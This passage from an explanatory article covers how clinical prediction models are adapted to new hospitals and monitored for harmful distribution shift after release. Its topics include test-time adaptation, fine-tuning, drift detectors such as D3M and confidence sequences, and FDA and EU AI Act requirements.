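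*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested a classifier trained on ordinary small photographs on images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, each at five strengths. In this favourable test, three adaptation methods raised accuracy by 12 to 13 percentage points on average. With TENT, accuracy rose from 86.9% to 90.9% for the mildest damage and from 56.5% to 81.4% for the strongest. Each method still made the model worse in 6 or 7 of the 75 conditions, mostly slight changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the original model was already at least 90% accurate.

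Results on medical images are much less consistent. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 methods at outlining organs or diseased tissue in seven types of image. At least 17 improved the outlines on chest X-rays, but only 6 did on microscope images of tissue. The study scored outlines by the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the correct outline to 1 for a perfect match. TENT raised it from 0.909 to 0.933 on the X-rays and lowered it from 0.803 to 0.789 on the tissue images. The best method on both alters each image's general appearance to resemble the training images. A hospital would need some labelled images of its own to test which methods work on its data.

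Adaptation can also change which parts of an image a model relies on. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) found that the stronger the adaptation, the more the explanations of a model's predictions changed. A pathologist who approved a model partly because of its explanations would have to review them again.

### Fine-tuning on a few labelled cases

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on labelled cases from the new site, often changing only some of its layers. A simple example, estimating a single risk, shows why this can beat both keeping the old model and starting again. Suppose the risk of a complication was 10% at the old hospital, measured very precisely, and is 15% at the new one. Using the old figure gives a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025. An estimate from n local patients has an expected squared error of 0.15 × 0.85/n, which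 falls to the same level at n = 51. With 51 patients, averaging the old figure and the local estimate halves the expected squared error to 0.00125. Fine-tuning is a similar compromise because it starts from the old model and moves part of the way towards the local data.

*MedAdaptAgent* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how many labelled images this takes. The researchers moved models of one type to ten new settings, where the models had to outline structures such as the prostate, the heart or a brain tumour. SAR and EATA, in the table, are variants of TENT designed to be more reliable.

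| Method | Labelled images | Average Dice | Transfers made worse (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0.483 | none |
| New batch averages | 0 | 0.439 | 6 |
| TENT | 0 | 0.457 | 6 |
| SAR | 0 | 0.278 | 7 |
| EATA | 0 | 0.277 | 7 |
| Partial fine-tuning | 1 | 0.457 | 7 |
| Partial fine-tuning | 5 | 0.737 | 1 |
| Partial fine-tuning | 20 | 0.697 | 1 |
| Method chosen for each site | 20 | 0.774 | 0 |

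Most of the gain came from sites where the original model did badly. With five labels, partial fine-tuning raised the brain tumour score from 0.449 to 0.826 but barely changed the prostate score, which started at 0.792. The fall in performance from five labels to twenty may be due to the training procedure, since with twenty the researchers held some labels back to decide when to stop training.

These figures are probably optimistic for a hospital, because slices from one patient's scan could appear in both the labelled and test images, making the test easier. Each figure comes from a single run, and the last row is for the researchers' own tool, which uses a language model to plan experiments. The difference between one label and five is still large enough to take seriously.

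Developers also have to use the same small labelled set to train the new version and to check it. In a separate experiment on classifying images, Gu and colleagues compared two ways to choose among the same candidate models, usually with 12 labelled images. Picking the model with the highest score on those images made performance worse in 13 of 52 cases. Replacing the original only when there was evidence of improvement made it worse in 9, and reduced the largest loss of AUC from 0.343 to 0.184. In one test on CT scans, however, this stricter rule rejected an update that turned out to be much better, because the gain on the few labelled scans was too small.

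### Retraining on local data

When the relationship between inputs and outcome has changed, for example because of a new treatment, Kellis recommends retraining on the most recent data. Unlike importance weighting or the label-shift formula, retraining doesn't require developers to say what changed. But it does require many recorded outcomes, especially if the change is small. In the complication example, if the new hospital's risk were 11% instead of 15%, a fresh estimate of that one number would need about 980 local patients to be as good as the old figure, and a full model has to learn many such numbers.

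Developers can keep the old cases in the training set to reduce noise, but the model then also learns the outdated relation from them. Local records can also be misleading if doctors acted on the model's earlier alarms, as in the feedback loops described at the start.

Some evidence from hospitals suggests that local retraining helps. Epic's second sepsis model, which used local records, outperformed the first. But it also used a new method, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from local data.

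### What local data add to a stable model

Local data let developers use relationships that a stable model discards. In the aspirin example, South Hospital gives aspirin mostly to non-smokers, so a prescription there indicates lower cancer risk. A model built with graph surgery does not use this relationship.

| Model used at South | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model trained at North | 0.100 |
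| Graph surgery, trained at North | 0.089 |
| Model fitted to South's own patients, with plenty of data | 0.086 |

In this example, prevention achieves about three quarters of the possible improvement without any data from South. The local model can achieve the rest, but it needs enough patients to estimate four risks, one for each combination of aspirin and pain. With about 40 diagnosed patients, its expected error is as low as that of North's ordinary model, but it needs about 160 to match surgery. With more inputs, it would need far more patients. The local model's eventual advantage would be larger if the unstable relation were stronger or the stable inputs weaker.

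The local model keeps its advantage only while local conditions stay the same. If South's doctors start prescribing aspirin as North's do, the local model will fail in the way graph surgery was meant to prevent.

### Adjusting a stable model at each site

Developers can combine the two approaches by using causal knowledge to decide what to keep and local data to fill in the rest. In the aspirin example, this works even without diagnoses from South. North's records give the rates of chest pain with and without cancer (40% and 10% for patients on aspirin, 80% and 20% for the rest), and the causal graph implies that these rates are the same at South. South's own records show pain in 12% of the patients on aspirin and 30.4% of the rest. The developers can now apply the label-shift formula within each group. Cancer affects (0.12 − 0.10)/(0.40 − 0.10) = 6.7% of patients on aspirin and (0.304 −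 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 17.3% of the others. For a patient with both aspirin and pain, the probability of cancer is

(0.067 × 0.4) / (0.067 × 0.4 + 0.933 × 0.1) = 22.2%

That is the true probability at South, where surgery alone predicted 36.4%. This result requires the graph. Applying the formula to all of South's patients together would give a cancer rate of 16.7% instead of the true 12.5%, because the change in aspirin use alters how often cancer causes pain.

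The method needs large samples because each estimate requires dividing by a small difference. If South had records for only 300 patients on aspirin, the standard error of the 6.7% estimate would be about 6 percentage points. The method would also fail if South's staff recorded pain differently, so the developers should still confirm some diagnoses.

With labelled cases, a hospital can adjust a few of the model's parameters and leave the rest unchanged. For example, in the model with environment corrections, it can estimate its own γₑ instead of averaging over the possible values. Kostin and colleagues propose choosing between ready-made candidates, which requires even less local data. Butler and colleagues also mention meta-learning, which uses several training environments to prepare a model to adapt quickly to a new one.

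A stable model can also serve as the starting point and the fallback. The hospital uses it from the first day, collects outcomes, and replaces it with a locally fitted version only if that version does better on local patients whose data were not used to fit it. If conditions change again, staff can return to the stable model while they collect new outcomes. The stable model will be a useful fallback only if its developers planned for that kind of change.

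## Monitoring a model after release

A hospital can correct a failing model, or return to its fallback model, only after someone notices the failure. Monitoring requires a record of what the model does, something to compare the record with, a rule for raising an alarm, and a person who will act on the alarm.

### Setting up a monitor

For each case, the team should record the inputs, the model's version and prediction, the time, and the outcome once it is known. It should also record what staff did after an alert, because treatment changes outcomes.

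The usual reference for comparison is held-out data from the training environment. A team can instead use data from the model's first months at its own hospital, but then a model that failed from the first day will look normal. Comparing each month only with the month before is riskier still, because the error rate can rise by half a percentage point a month, or six points a year, without any single comparison looking unusual.

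In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that an alarm should signal only harmful shifts, because unnecessary alarms cause delays and make a model expensive to run. The user of their method sets the tolerance, either as a maximum rise in the error or as an absolute limit, such as a minimum accuracy of 80%.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* suggests that a hospital could log alerts for periodic review by its data stewards or model governance committee. Periodic review suits slow drift, but an alert about a sudden failure has to reach someone who can switch the model off the same day.

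### Tests of whether the inputs have changed

Inputs arrive immediately, so many monitors start with them. A two-sample test calculates how often two samples from the same distribution would differ by as much as the old and new inputs do. Such tests work poorly on raw images, which have thousands of pixels. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, therefore compared ways of condensing images before testing them. The best method overall used the deployed classifier itself:

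1. Run the classifier on old and new images, and keep the probability it gives to each of its ten classes.
2. For each class, find the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 70% of the old images but only 55% of the new ones get a probability below 0.1, the gap at that point is 15 points.
3. Raise an alarm if any of the ten gaps is significant at the 0.5% level, which keeps the chance of a false alarm across all ten at or below 5%.

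The researchers altered two collections of small images in many ways, such as adding noise, rotating images or removing images of one class. The table shows the share of these shifts that each of three methods detected.

| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Test on the deployed classifier's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
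| Second classifier, trained to tell old images from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

A test on the deployed classifier's outputs needed 20 images to detect about half of the large shifts, but 10,000 for the small ones. Removing images of one class, a label shift, was especially hard to detect. The test caught it 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000.

Some of the shifts the test detected were harmless. In one dataset, the training photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones showed the other side. The test correctly detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new photographs. The test even detected a shift between the standard training and test images of the MNIST handwritten digits, which researchers had treated as randomly split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, which does not affect accuracy.

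Rabanser and colleagues use the classifier that tells old images from new to judge whether a shift is harmful. A person labels the images it most confidently classifies as new, and the team checks the deployed model's predictions against those labels. This required labeling between one in a thousand and one in a hundred of the images. However, it measures accuracy on the most unusual images, which may be lower than overall accuracy.

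### Checks on single predictions

A test that needs a sample of patients comes too late to help the first unusual patient, so monitors can also check each prediction before anyone acts on it. Saria and Subbaswamy describe two criteria for this check. Under the density principle, a prediction is more reliable if the training data contain similar cases. Under the local fit principle, it is more reliable if the model was accurate on those cases.

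Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, combined the two in a method called resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE). It measures how much a prediction would change if the model had learned from a different sample of the same population. The direct way to find out is to draw a new training set from the old one, with repeats allowed, retrain the model, and do this many times. RUE avoids the retraining by estimating the new parameters with a formula:

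θ* ≈ θ − H⁻¹ · L · (w* − w)

Here θ holds the finished model's parameters, and w* counts how often each training case appears in the new set. w is a list of ones, since each case appears once in the original set. L records how each case's loss changes with the parameters, and H is the curvature of the total loss. The program makes a prediction with each θ*, and the spread of these predictions is the uncertainty score.

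For a model that predicts the average length of stay in each group of patients, the score works out as the typical error in the group divided by the square root of its size:

| Similar patients in the training data | Typical error on them | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 days | 0.2 days |
| 4 | 2 days | 1 day |
| 100 | 10 days | 1 day |

The RUE score rises when there are few similar patients or when the model predicts badly for them. In a neural network, RUE treats two patients as similar if changing the parameters affects their predictions in similar ways, even if their raw measurements differ.

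Schulam and Saria tested the score on eight regression datasets by measuring how well it picked out predictions that were wrong by more than a chosen amount. It did better than three alternatives in most comparisons. On data from a power plant, though, no method had an AUC above 0.56, which is close to guessing. The networks were small, and most were trained on about 600 cases or fewer. Calculating H⁻¹ directly would be impractical for a network with millions of parameters, and they left tests of faster approximations to later work.

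A prediction with a low score can still be unsafe to act on. The pneumonia data contained many patients with asthma, and the models predicted their survival accurately, so these patients would pass both criteria. But the score does not account for the intensive care that kept them alive. Saria and Subbaswamy note that people are often good at finding cases where a model is confident and wrong, and mention methods in which staff or paid volunteers look for them.

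### Why repeating an ordinary test causes false alarms

Once outcomes are known, a team can track the model's error rate directly, but most statistical tests are designed for a single look at the data. If nothing has changed, testing each month's patients separately at the 5% level gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²), and weekly testing gives a 93% chance.

Running each test on all the data collected so far slows this rise, because successive tests share most of their data, but does not stop it. The average changes with each new outcome, so every test is another chance to find it unusually high or low by chance. In a simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas repeatedly recalculated an ordinary statistical bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. The share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

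One remedy is to divide the permitted false alarm rate among the tests, for example half to the first, a quarter to the second and so on. With 10% to divide, the tenth test must then meet a level of about 0.01%, so the team could miss a real failure that began late. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds that hold at all times together:

1. Choose a loss and a tolerance, such as a rise of 5 percentage points in the error rate.
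2. From held-out labelled cases, calculate an upper bound on the model's error rate in the training environment.
3. After each new outcome, recalculate a lower bound on its error rate in deployment.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If no harmful shift occurs, the probability that this procedure ever raises an alarm stays below the chosen level, however often the team checks. The procedure works with outcomes that arrive late or in batches. In tests on altered images, it distinguished harmful changes from harmless ones. Moving handwritten digits sideways looks trivial to a person but consistently harmed the classifier's performance, while several more noticeable changes did not.

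The guarantee makes detection slower. Suppose the error rate on 1,000 held-out cases is 10%. In one of the simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a sample of that size added about 2.5 points of uncertainty, so with a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm would sound when the lower bound on the new error rate passed 17.5%. If the true rate rises to 20%, an ordinary one-off bound at the 5% level needs about 700 outcomes to have a 50% chance of passing that threshold, and a bound that holds at all times needs more. The earlier calculation needed only 102 outcomes because it assumed a single test, a precisely known old error rate and no tolerance.

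A long good record can also hide a recent failure, because when conditions drift, the test tracks the average error since monitoring began. If the error rate is 10% for the first 1,000 patients and then jumps to 20%, this average reaches 17.5% only after another 3,000 patients. A team can avoid this by starting a new test at regular intervals, but then it must accept occasional false alarms. If it starts a test with every outcome and allows each test a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the average wait before a false alarm is guaranteed to be at least 1,000 outcomes, or 50 days at 20 patients a day.

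### D3M: using disagreement in place of outcomes

Outcomes may take weeks to arrive, and input tests also flag harmless changes. Viet Nguyen, Changjian Shui and colleagues designed D3M (disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring) to detect harmful shifts without using outcomes. Many models can fit the same training data equally well. When they disagree about a new patient, the training data don't fully determine the answer, so the deployed model's answer is partly arbitrary and more likely to be wrong.

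1. *Train.* The developers build a network whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each patient instead of a single score. The deployed model predicts from the average.
2. *Calibrate.* They take a sample of held-out patients, without outcomes, and draw 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from those ranges. For each set, the program calculates the share of patients for whom it disagrees with the deployed model, and keeps the highest share. Repeating this on 1,000 samples shows how high the figure normally gets.
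3. *Deploy.* The program calculates the same figure for a sample of new patients. If it exceeds, say, 95% of the calibration figures, the program raises an alarm.

Suppose the highest disagreement in calibration is below 11% in 95% of samples. The hospital then starts to admit more 70-year-olds, who were common in the training data. A test on the inputs may detect this change, but disagreement stays at 9%, so D3M raises no alarm. If the hospital opens a children's ward and disagreement rises to 16%, D3M raises an alarm. D3M doesn't require the hospital to store the training data, which helps with privacy.

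The guarantees of Nguyen and colleagues apply to an idealised version that can search every model with a low error in the training environment for the one that disagrees most. They assume a yes-or-no outcome and pure covariate shift, with no concept shift. Under those assumptions, each check has a false alarm rate close to the chosen level. Detection is reliable with enough patients if the highest possible disagreement is greater in deployment than in training. The number of patients that suffices is proportional to

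1 / (ξ − 2ε)²

where ε is the deployed model's error in the training environment and ξ is the largest rise in disagreement for any one alternative model. If ε is 5%, a rise of 20 points requires four times as many patients as a rise of 30 points. In some cases one alternative disagrees more than before but the overall maximum does not rise. D3M then detects the shift no more often than it raises false alarms, however many patients the hospital collects.

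The paper proves that if errors increase, some accurate alternative must disagree more with the deployed model, provided the alternatives include the true rule. Its proof of the converse, that more disagreement means more errors, requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the size of the shift, measured as the largest change in the share of any group of patients. But the patients on whom two models disagree are such a group, so disagreement cannot rise by more than the size of the shift. No real shift can meet this condition, so support for the converse has to come from the experiments.

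The hospital experiments used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. The first experiment tested a model built on data from before 2018 in half-year steps to the end of 2021. The model's performance hardly fell, even when the death rate rose from 3.5% to 4.5% in the first half of 2020, and D3M raised few alarms compared with other methods. The second experiment trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on samples that included more and more patients over 85. Performance fell clearly, and D3M and all the competing methods detected the change. Because this age shift was extreme, with death rates of 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one, D3M's main advantage in these experiments was that it raised few alarms when performance held steady.

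On a smaller heart disease dataset, D3M was unreliable with few patients. It detected a harmful shift 38% of the time with 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50, and the results varied widely between runs. With 200 patients it reached 99%. These rates are probably optimistic, because D3M's settings were chosen partly by how well they detected these same shifts, which a hospital cannot do in advance. The rates also include only runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on held-out data, although a hospital could apply that filter itself.

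D3M's false alarm rate applies to each check, so weekly checks at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms a year. Two other methods are designed for continuous checking with few or no true outcomes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) adapts the approach of Podkopaev and Ramdas by replacing the true errors with estimates from a second model, and raises an alarm when high estimates become significantly more common. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of true outcomes with predicted ones to detect harmful shifts sooner. A shift can also make an error estimator inaccurate, so a few true outcomes are useful for checking it.

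### How monitoring fails

Too many alarms can make staff ignore all of them. A team that tests 50 independent inputs every day at the 1% level will get a false alarm every two days on average, in addition to any alarms caused by real but harmless changes.

Concept shift can be impossible to detect without outcomes. Suppose a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis while its patients and measurements stay the same. Input tests, uncertainty scores and disagreement between models will show no change. The model may now be wrong far more often, but detecting this would require outcomes recorded under the new definition.

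A team that tracks a model's errors can still overlook some if it doesn't learn every patient's outcome. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the model flags 60 of the 100. Doctors send every flagged patient for a diagnostic test, but only a tenth of the others. They find the 60 flagged cases and about 4 of the 40 the model missed, so the model appears to catch 94% of cases (60 of 64) when it actually catches 60%. If the hospital chooses that tenth at random, the team can correct the estimate by counting each of those 4 cases ten times. If doctors choose whom to test by symptoms, the team can correct the estimate only if it knows how they chose.

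Treating the patients a model flags can also hide its errors. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 20 of them do. Perhaps 50 would have deteriorated without early treatment, and it prevented 30 of those cases. Or perhaps only 20 would have deteriorated, treatment helped nobody, and the other 80 alerts were false. The outcomes are the same in both cases, so monitoring them cannot distinguish a useful model from one that has become much worse. A team that assumes the 80 alerts were false may raise the threshold and withdraw treatment that was working.

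To separate the two, the hospital needs to know what happens without the alert. It can run a new version silently before releasing it, or randomly withhold alerts for patients near the threshold, where doctors are least certain that an alert helps. Withholding alerts for high-risk patients would usually be unethical.

There is little field evidence on how well detectors work. Rabanser and colleagues, Schulam and Saria, Podkopaev and Ramdas, and Nguyen and colleagues all used stored or simulated data, and none measured whether an alarm led staff to act in time or whether patients did better. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off the Epic sepsis model after a jump in the number of alerts, but detecting that jump required no special method.

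### From alarm to repair

After an alarm, the team should first look for faults in the data, such as a changed unit of measurement or an empty field, because these are common and quick to repair. If it finds none, it can obtain outcomes for a few dozen recent cases to see whether the errors are real. While it investigates, the team can warn users, restrict the model to patients it still handles well, or switch the model off. Switching it off is also risky, because staff who rely on its alerts may miss cases they would once have caught.

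Rolling back to an earlier version works if an update caused the failure. If the hospital has changed its scanners, the earlier version will probably fail too, unless its developers protected it against that change. When rolling back won't work, the team needs a correction or a new model, and should run it alongside the old one without using its outputs before switching. The team should also replace the reference data, or the monitor will keep comparing the new model with the old one's record.

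Saria and Subbaswamy warn that maintenance is harder in systems with several components. A new version of one model can change the inputs of another, so repairing the first may cause dataset shift for the second.

### What regulators require

In the United States, the maker of a medical device usually needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This would make regular retraining slow. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency the power to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes in advance and can then make them without a new application. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

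- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing updates
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

Makers choose whether to submit a plan, and the guidance is not binding. A plan could cover yearly retraining on new records from the same types of scanner. If an unforeseen shift requires a change outside the plan, the maker may need a new authorisation, so repairing a model under a plan still depends partly on anticipating the shift.

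The European Union's AI Act sets duties before and after release for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires training data to reflect the setting where people will use the system, as far as the system's purpose demands. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's lifetime. It also covers adversarial examples, and feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release.

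Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to collect and analyse performance data after release under a written monitoring plan. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions, and must suspend use and inform the provider if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Article 43 resembles the FDA's plans in that a system that continues to learn does not need a new assessment for changes the provider specified at the first one.

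These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A separate EU law already requires makers of medical devices to monitor their products after sale.

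Neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act prescribes a particular statistical test or a limit on false alarms. Providers depend on hospitals for outcome data. If a hospital sends only inputs and predictions, the provider can run input tests and D3M, but it cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged.
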